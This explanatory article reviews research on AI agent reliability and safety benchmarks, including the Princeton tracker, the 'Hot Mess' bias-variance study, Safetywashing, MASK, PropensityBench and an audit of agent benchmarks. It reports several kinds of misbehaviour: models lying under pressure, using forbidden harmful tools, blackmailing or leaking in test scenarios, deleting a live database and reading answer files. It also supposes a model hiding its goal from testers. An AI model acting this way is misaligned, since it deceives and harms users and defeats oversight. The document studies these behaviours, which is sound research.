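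Consistent failure has some value, because the bookkeeper can stop giving an assistant the jobs it always gets wrong, and a developer can look for the cause. But consistency does nothing to limit the damage if the assistant always deletes the wrong folder. The next section discusses this difference between random and systematic errors.

The agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording the instructions substantially lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA. An agent that misreads a web question can start an entirely different search, whereas an agent handling airline requests has the same few tools even when it misreads one.

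Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, but on GAIA they were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures. Telling them apart matters more than calibration for an agent that is supposed to stop and ask when unsure.

### Is reliability independent of capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes all four dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. This is partly true of how they are defined. An agent that failed every task and correctly reported zero confidence would get perfect scores for outcome consistency and predictability, so a high score on either doesn't require accuracy.

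In the results, though, more accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.88. Accuracy's correlation with predictability is about 0.90. Its correlation with outcome consistency is about 0.57, because the least accurate agents are more consistent than their accuracy rank would suggest. Of the three main dimensions that a ceiling could affect, robustness correlates least with accuracy, at about 0.50.

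Some of this follows from the formulas. An agent that always claims 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.59 if it succeeds half the time. If its accuracy rises to 90%, the score rises to 0.91, although the agent has learned nothing about which tasks it will fail. Better models may also be more reliable for reasons unrelated to the formulas, but the overall score mixes the two effects.

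*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, makes the narrower claim that gains in accuracy do not automatically produce gains in reliability. The tracker supports this. One agent with an accuracy of 50.3% has a reliability of 0.80, while another with 52.8% has 0.73. That is a large difference, since reliability scores in the whole table range from 0.69 to 0.87. Someone choosing between the two agents on accuracy alone would pick the less reliable one.

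The claim that reliability is improving slowly is harder to assess, because reliability scores start much higher than accuracy scores and so are bound to climb more slowly. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but already has a reliability of 0.69. Robustness makes up a third of that reliability score, and the agent's robustness is already 0.92, so it can rise by at most 0.08.

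For some models, however, accuracy and reliability improved by similar proportions when measured by how far each remained from a perfect score. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the airline tasks fell from about 40% to 21%, and the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell from 0.19 to 0.11, so both roughly halved. This is only one pair of models on the benchmark where reliability improved most, and the lack of progress on GAIA still supports the researchers' view.

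Rabanser and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They note that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also say they chose their metrics before running the experiments, so that they could not pick the ones that made progress look slow.

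### Objections to the data and the weights

With only 26 airline tasks, a single task that changes from unanimous to mixed can move a model's outcome consistency by more than three points out of 100, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had good reason to drop the other 24 of the original 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in them, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's own policy. A wrong answer key can make an agent that confidently follows the policy look overconfident.

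Removing the flawed tasks substantially raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and predictability. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* page gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a predictability of 0.65 at a high reasoning setting. On the 26 sound tasks, the model scored 67.7% and 0.78, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The flawed tasks therefore accounted for much of the model's apparently poor self-knowledge.

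In GAIA, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host them. This would inflate accuracy. They also found that a missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, which could inflate consistency because the agents would fail those tasks on every run. The researchers fixed both problems for the final version.

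The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which is older and less capable than many of the models it graded. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four grading models on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting or wording alone could alter their verdicts. The Princeton researchers acknowledge this limitation and plan to check the safety measures against human judgement. The limitation doesn't affect accuracy or outcome consistency, because a program scores those by comparing the result with the correct one.

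GPT-4o also wrote the reworded instructions, and they were not always equivalent to the originals. One GAIA-style example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks about Paris, which removes a step. Another example changes a request to check in three bags into one that mentions "a few bags with me", three in total. Rewording may therefore make some tasks easier and others harder for reasons unrelated to robustness.

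Equal weights are another choice that affects the results. The top three agents on the tracker have overall scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. If consistency counted only outcomes, not the order of actions or the cost, all three would score between 0.87 and 0.88 and their order would reverse. The researchers reply that users should choose weights for their own purposes. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps every time, while someone looking for ideas would find that useless. This advice is sensible, but it also means that small differences in the overall ranking carry little information.

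The study doesn't test whether its scores predict accidents. The researchers argue that measuring severity could have given early warning about Replit's agent, which deleted a live database, but they did not test that agent. They also used only one software framework for each benchmark, and a different one might change how often an agent retries or checks its work.

A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, and people might tolerate a 1% failure rate even if the failures were unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues answer that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent had reached even 99.9% would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Running the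 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and even if none failed, the results would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

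## Whether errors are random or systematic

In the previous section, the steady assistant always failed the same four of ten kinds of filing job, while the erratic one had a 40% chance of failing any job. The steady assistant's repeated errors suggest a fixed misunderstanding or a wrong goal, which people can correct once they notice it. The erratic assistant's random errors look more like accidents, and a second attempt may succeed if the first did no lasting damage.

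Whether errors are random or systematic also affects which harms to expect from more powerful AI systems. Some researchers mainly fear that such systems will pursue a wrong goal steadily and skilfully. If capable systems fail mostly at random, harm from blunders becomes more likely relative to harm from pursuing a wrong goal.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argued for the second possibility in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Fears about misaligned superintelligence tend to assume that a very intelligent system will be very coherent, meaning that all its behaviour serves one consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans are intelligent and still constantly undermine their own aims.

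To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

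This is a survey of opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken clever plans they could not follow for incoherence. Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent system could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies a fifth of it coherently has an effectiveness of 20, compared with 5 for a system with a capability of 10 that applies half.

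### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same questions and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and has nothing to do with prejudice here. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The study defines

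error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For a job that either succeeds or fails, score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1. If an assistant succeeds with probability p, its average score is p, and

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

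Here are the averages for the two assistants over ten kinds of job.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared bias | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.6 |

The erratic assistant's incoherence equals its success rate because, for any single job, dividing p(1 − p) by 1 − p leaves p. Over a set of jobs, incoherence is the probability that the assistant succeeds when someone picks one of its failures at random and reruns that job.

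Incoherence therefore depends on ability, and it can rise even when both kinds of error fall. Suppose the erratic assistant improves from 60% to 90% on every job. Its squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.24 to 0.09, but its incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the steady assistant also reaches 90%, by mastering three more kinds of job, its incoherence stays at 0.

### Whether the link with ability holds in the study

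Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and small programs called unit tests check the result. They also included questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance reflects sensitivity to those examples.

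On SWE-bench, the link between incoherence and ability is exact. The study applies squared error to each unit test, so a model's incoherence on a test equals its pass rate on that test.

For multiple-choice questions, the study splits the error in three ways. The Brier version sums squared errors over all options. If a model gives one answer to a four-option question and is right 60% of the time, its incoherence is 0.60 when its wrong answers are all the same option and 0.73 when they are spread evenly over the other three. Incoherence no longer always equals the success rate, but it still rises with it.

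The main results use a version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the most common answer almost all the weight. When a model answers outright, the result for one question is approximately

incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − p)

where m is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If the right answer is the most common, m equals p and incoherence is close to 1. The erratic assistant would score almost 1 instead of 0.6, while the steady one would still score 0. This formula does not cover the main results for the commercial models, because the researchers asked those models to state a probability for each option.

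The third version counts each answer as right or wrong. Its bias and variance cannot be averaged separately over a set of questions, so the study reports no incoherence score for it. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with all three versions, so the results probably do not depend on one formula. But a model's errors on questions it usually gets right tend to count as random under both the Brier and KL versions, so neither measures the type of error independently of the model's ability.

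### Longer reasoning and more random errors

The study's most consistent finding is that models were more incoherent on questions where they wrote more reasoning and on SWE-bench tasks where they took more actions. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high.

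Question difficulty could also explain why errors are more random when models reason longer, since models spend longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. A commenter on the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes but shouldn't produce more wrong goals, so the random share of the error should rise.

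If a model had the same success rate on every question in a group, a harder group would have a lower success rate and, under squared error, lower incoherence. The opposite result must come from how failures are distributed across questions. For example, a model might always answer nine in ten easy questions correctly and always fail the tenth, for an incoherence of 0, but have an even chance on every hard question, for an incoherence of 0.5. Difficulty can therefore explain the finding only if harder questions make a model unsure instead of consistently wrong.

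To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern with the number of actions on SWE-bench.

This makes it unlikely that differences between questions explain everything, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors. A run may be long because the model was already uncertain which answer to give. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that look plausible only after a long argument. The mistakes in longer runs would then fall on more options, which in the four-option example raises incoherence from 0.60 to as much as 0.73 without changing accuracy.

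The researchers came closer to testing the cause by changing the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were the main cause of random errors, larger budgets should have increased them. Long runs therefore seem to be at least partly a sign that a model is struggling. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct mistakes, but they could not confirm this because the companies do not publish how their budgets work.

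### Larger models and averaged answers

As Qwen3 models increased in size, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group of questions, but on the hardest questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

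The study's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. This seems a fairer summary, although the hardest questions are arguably the best guide to work near the limit of a model's ability. The Princeton study also found that larger models were often less consistent, but it measured agreement between all runs, including successful ones.

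Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, while bias under the Brier measure stayed the same. Averaging the erratic assistant's outcomes in groups of four would reduce its variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and its incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27.

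When errors are random and only the final answer matters, people can reduce them by taking a majority vote over repeated answers. If an assistant has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each try, a majority vote over 11 independent answers would be right about 75% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time. It is also little use for an agent that acts as it goes, because the first attempt could delete files before there are other attempts to compare it with.

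### Small models that imitate an optimiser

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that improves a solution step by step. This optimiser moved towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and the models learned to predict its next step from its current position. The models had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

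Hägele and colleagues then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the end points scattered. As models got larger, they got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it.

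Variance has a different meaning in this experiment. The researchers removed the randomness from the models' output, so a model always follows the same path from the same starting point. The variance comes from differences between starting points. High variance here means that a model's success depends on where it starts, which is a systematic weakness, and rerunning the model from the same point would not help.

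*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises another problem. The smallest models had a large bias because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they were aiming for a different point. All the training examples also led to the right place, so the experiment shows only how skill develops when the goal is correct. Assessing a system that might have learned a wrong goal would require more than that.

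### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

In ordinary language, an incoherent agent works against itself and gets little done, but the study's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model fails or how effective it is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million. Its incoherence is almost 1, although it hardly ever fails. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0. A commenter adds that in some games the best strategy is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player could look very inconsistent.

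*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses "incoherence" to mean nearly the opposite. It examines whether models' probability estimates fit together. For example, the chance of rain should equal the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind. The paper compares estimates from three wordings of each question, and calls discrepancies that scatter around zero "instability" and those that persist under every wording "incoherence". Its "incoherence" is therefore closer to what Hägele and colleagues call bias.

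One of the Hot Mess researchers accepted part of this criticism in a reply to the post. The researcher proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence", describe the link with model size as inconsistent, and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where they had first written "evidence". They also list the need for tasks with well-defined answers as a limitation. The paper's abstract now describes models' failures as becoming more incoherent, while the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the earlier wording, which describes the models themselves that way.

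### Random errors and dangerous goals

The main safety question is whether mostly random errors make a dangerous goal less likely. The researchers argue that a system with a stable wrong goal should fail repeatedly in the same direction, which would appear as bias. A system whose failures vary from run to run would at least not pursue an unintended goal consistently across all its copies.

This inference is reasonable for goals that show up in most runs. But suppose an agent completes a job properly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and in the remaining run skilfully disables its owner's backups to get what it wants. Under squared error its incoherence is 0.999, the same as if it had mistyped a folder name in that run. The measure only compares runs with one another, so it can't detect a long, well-organised plan within a single run. Replying to the critical post, the researcher acknowledged that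 the study did not examine whether errors within one run are consistent with each other.

A model that hides its goal poses a related problem. If it behaves well whenever it might be under test, testers will see only its unintended errors, which may be mostly random. The researchers answer that such a model would count as biased because it consistently brings about an unwanted outcome. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but the measurement would detect the bias only if it covered situations in which the model does so.

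Bias does not prove that a system has the wrong goal either. An assistant that reads "old layout" as a folder of old invoices on every run has an incoherence of 0, and its only fault is a misunderstanding. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post from March 2026, makes a similar complaint about variance, arguing that the incoherence score combines agents that lose track of information, agents that never look for it, and agents that have it but weigh it wrongly. The post predicts that lost information causes most failures on long tasks, but it reports no tests of this. These failures could also be either random or systematic, since an agent that never asks questions may make the same wrong guess every time.

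### What follows for accidents and for future systems

The results support treating accidents on long tasks as partly random for the models in the study, so one successful trial is weak evidence that a job is safe. If an agent destroys data in one run out of 50, a single trial will miss the problem 98% of the time, and 50 independent trials will all miss it about 36% of the time.

Predictions about future systems are much less certain. Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect inconsistent failures but test neither. The first is that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems consistently pursue a fixed goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and companies have built those by training for that ability. Companies are also training agents hard to complete long tasks. The second reason is more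 persuasive: small errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them, and many real actions are irreversible. How much this matters depends on how well future agents notice their own mistakes.

The prediction also assumes that the training objective is the right one. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. More capable models can reduce the first gap, along with variance, but getting better at the training objective does not close the second. The researchers therefore expect systematic errors to dominate where the objective is poorly chosen. The study's tasks mostly avoid this problem because they have an answer key or unit tests. A firm's year-end accounts have neither. If developers reward an agent for accounts that merely look finished, a more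 capable agent may learn to produce such accounts more consistently.

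## Comparisons across many models: do safety scores track capability?

Running one model many times shows how it fails, but finding out whether more capable models are safer requires comparing models. Researchers score many models on general ability and on a safety test, then check how closely the two rankings agree. The results range from close agreement to nearly opposite rankings, largely because safety tests give high scores for different behavior.

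### How to correlate safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this method to AI safety tests. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a "safety" benchmark, when almost any larger model would have done better on it.

They compared 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and the same spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. With only two tests whose results agreed fairly well, this combination would be the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. A model one unit above average on both would get 1.41, and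 a model one unit above on the first and one below on the second would get 0.

The best combination of the 12 test scores accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, after reversing any measure on which a high number meant less safety. Here are some of the correlations, which the paper gives as percentages.

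| Test | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing fewer US stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
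| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving harmlessly in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the math sections of two American school exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. Ability tests for chat models correlate with each other at 0.68 on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track general ability about as closely as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues found this problem in roughly half of the safety tests they examined.

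### Knowledge tests and propensity tests

The tests at the top of the table mostly measure what a model knows, while most of those lower down measure how it tends to behave. A model can do well on ETHICS by recognising that an action is wrong, without having to refrain from it. In the sycophancy test, a model may know the right answer and still give the one the user wants to hear. The more capable chat models did this more often.

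BBQ, a test of social bias, shows the contrast within a single benchmark. Some of its questions come with a text that contains the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on these questions correlated with capability at +0.77. In the others, the text leaves the answer open and the model has to avoid guessing from a stereotype, and the correlation was −0.37. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the first kind of question as a safety measure.

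WMDP is an exception because it is a knowledge test whose safety scores have a strong negative correlation with capability. It asks about biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or attack a system, and the researchers gave safety points for wrong answers. More capable models know more, so they were bound to score worse.

Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity without measuring how safety scores correlate with general ability. For example, researchers use "adversarial robustness" both for coping with trick questions and for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Scores on ANLI, a trick-question test using sentences that earlier models handled poorly, had a correlation of +0.82, compared with −0.31 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks.

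The choice of formula can also create a correlation. The Brier score, the Princeton study's measure of predictability, can improve just because a model succeeds more often. If a model succeeds with probability p and always states confidence c, its expected score (here, lower is better) is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score has one term for calibration error and another that depends only on the success rate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

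### Should safety research be separable from capability?

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research by goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They argue that companies will keep making models more capable, so a safety property that improves along with capability will probably improve whether or not safety researchers work on it. Those researchers would do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy. Ren and colleagues also worry that companies under public pressure and scientists applying for grants can benefit from calling ordinary progress "safety". They want researchers to report how scores on every new safety test correlate with capability.

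They accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but add that such systems could do more harm when people misuse them. Under their definition, teaching the bookkeeper's assistant to read folder names would be capability research, even though it would have saved the invoices. The definition is a reasonable way to decide which research needs extra support. It is less useful to a firm choosing an assistant, because the firm wants to keep its invoices whether the remedy is called "safety" or "capability".

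The argument also assumes that capability gains will solve the problem soon enough. Even if safety scores correlate highly with capability, the best models may fail too often for their intended use, and someone has to deal with those failures until models improve.

A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good test either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned safety scores at random would have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. An observed correlation of +0.33 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +0.6, so some of the "weak" correlations may be stronger than they appear.

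A positive correlation might also come from safety training alone, if newer and more capable models received more of it. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants and includes most safety training. Among these models, capability still had a correlation of +0.70 with TruthfulQA and −0.66 with sycophancy, so later safety training cannot fully explain either result. It may partly explain the TruthfulQA result, because scores rose more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models. Comparing base models also does not control for other changes over time, such as better selection of the training text.

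### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

TruthfulQA is often used as a test of honesty, but a model can score well on it just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to remove this effect. They first ask a model a neutral question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They repeat it to see whether the model gives a stable answer, which they treat as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, for instance by having it write promotional material, and compare what it writes with its belief. If B is the belief, S the statement made under pressure and T the truth, then

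the model is accurate if B = T

the model lies if S contradicts B

A model that repeats a wrong figure it believes is inaccurate but honest, because honesty depends on whether it writes what it believes. If it knows the right figure and writes a different one, it is dishonest even though its belief is accurate.

The researchers compared 27 models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough stand-in for ability. Compute had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that only counted true answers would have missed the decline in honesty.

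The negative correlation may partly reflect how the honesty score is calculated. The score is one minus the share of lies, so a model gets credit for evasive answers and for questions on which it has no stable belief. These cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, depending on the model. If two models at opposite ends of that range both lied in half of the remaining cases, their honesty scores would be 62.5 and 67.5. The less knowledgeable model could therefore score five points higher without being any less prone to lie. This difference is small compared with the leaderboard's range of about 42 to 96, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

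In a forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report that other versions of the honesty measure gave weaker negative correlations. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but they are not confident that it gets worse. One of them adds in a discussion of the paper that the test misses lies of omission, because it classes a model that misleads by leaving out a fact as evasive rather than lying.

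Later models have done much better than the original trend would suggest. Of ten prominent models in the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases. On the leaderboard, which uses a separate private set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 has since scored 95.3 with extended reasoning, and the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

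Honesty has also fallen while ability rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that they outperformed their predecessors on most ability tests, but that Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. These rises and falls within one company fit the view in *The MASK Benchmark* that honesty scores depend largely on design decisions and later training.

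### Giving every model the means to do harm

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separates propensity from ability in a different way. Each of its 5,874 tasks gives an agent two simulated tools for the same job. The safe tool always returns an error, and the harmful one is explicitly forbidden. Over 12 stages, messages from increasingly senior people add pressure, for example by bringing the deadline closer. The score is the share of tasks in which the agent eventually uses the harmful tool. Even a weak model can operate that tool because it needs no input, so a low score is unlikely to come from inability.

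When asked directly, the 12 models answered in more than 99% of cases, on average, that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. A test of whether they knew the rule would therefore have given them almost equal scores. Their behaviour varied far more. OpenAI's o3 used the tool in 10.5% of tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%.

OpenAI's o4-mini used a harmful tool in 15.8% of tasks when the tool's name sounded dangerous and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same. The model's ability also stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that a safety score can change when capability does not.

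Sehwag and colleagues compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people choose between anonymous models' answers. They found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10, calculated from the scores themselves rather than their ranks. They describe this in the text as a correlation between capability and safety, but in a figure caption as one between capability and harmful propensity. The correlation is so weak that its direction hardly matters. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, but 12 models are too few to establish this. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.5 to +0.6.

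The individual rates also don't predict everyday behaviour well, because an agent's safe tool rarely fails every time in practice. The test is better suited to comparing how models respond to the same temptation.

### Testing the same models on several safety benchmarks

The studies so far used different models and tests, so their correlations are hard to compare. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran several safety benchmarks on one set of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score.

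The benchmarks require quite different behaviour. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the information its tools return. In AgentHarm, an agent receives requests to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but the researchers have results for only five models.

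Their capability score was the average of rescaled scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They compared it with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success on simulated customer service tasks for an online shop, resistance to jailbreaks, and how often a model avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios where doing so would serve its purpose.

| Outcome | Models | Correlation with capability |
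|---|---|---|
| Completing customer service tasks | 20 | +0.60 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, larger set | 40 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | +0.08 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, larger set | 41 | +0.34 |

In the original set, the more knowledgeable models were better at the job but more often chose blackmail or leaking. Weaker models may not have noticed that they had material for blackmail, although the audit did not test this. The trend had large exceptions. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which had one of the higher knowledge scores, did so in 1%.

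The correlation of −0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +0.09. The difference between the two outcomes is more certain. Among the 20 models with results for both, capability had correlations of +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, a difference of about 1.0 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). A buyer therefore could not assume that a model skilled at customer service would also behave well in these scenarios.

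When the researchers added 19 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16. Among the new models alone it was +0.07. The interval for the change includes zero, so these results don't show that the correlation has disappeared in newer models. The larger set is also not an independent test, because it contains the original models and the researchers decided to expand it after seeing their first results. A change in the mix of developers does not explain the weaker correlation. When the researchers drew sets of 21 models from the larger group with the same mix as the original, the typical correlation was still only −0.17.

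### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how little harm a model did on AgentHarm and how well it recognised harmless records on R-Judge. Their first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64, plausibly because models that refuse harmful work also tend to see danger in harmless records.

This could happen without any change in the models. When the researchers repeatedly picked seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative. Someone who tested only seven models could therefore have reported either a trade-off or its opposite.

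Another early result shrank as more models were added. Among the first nine models, recognising harmless records correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, which would have suggested that this skill was little more than general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. Both examples are a reason for caution about other results from small samples, including PropensityBench, which covers 12 models, and the link between instruction-following and safe behaviour in LPS-Bench, which is based on 13.

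### When inability looks like safety

AgentHarm gives points for each part of a harmful task that an agent completes, and the audit used one minus the average score as its safety score. A failed attempt therefore counts as safe, much as an unfinished task did in SafePro. Suppose a weak agent tries every harmful task but completes only 11% of the work on average. Its safety score is 0.89, which is higher than the 0.70 of a stronger agent that refuses 70% of the tasks and completes the rest in full.

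Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the audit, had the highest AgentHarm score, 0.89. It may have scored high because it could not complete the harmful tasks, but it may also have refused many of them. Wang and colleagues had another model count refusals, and the refusal rate correlated with the AgentHarm score at 0.69. Refusals explain much of the ranking, but the official score does not distinguish them from failed attempts.

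Whether a safety score should count a model's inability to help with harmful tasks depends on how the score is used. It should if the goal is to estimate how much damage a criminal could do with the current model, because a less capable model gives less effective help. But that score could badly mislead someone predicting the risk from the next version, which may be just as likely to comply with harmful requests and better at carrying them out.

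InjecAgent has a related problem, because weaker models often produce output that the scoring program cannot read. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those cases. Counting every unusable output as a successful attack lowers that figure to 12%, while counting every one as safe raises it to 74%. Since more capable models produced usable output more often, the way unusable output is counted can change how strongly the safety score appears to depend on capability.

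### Why always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690

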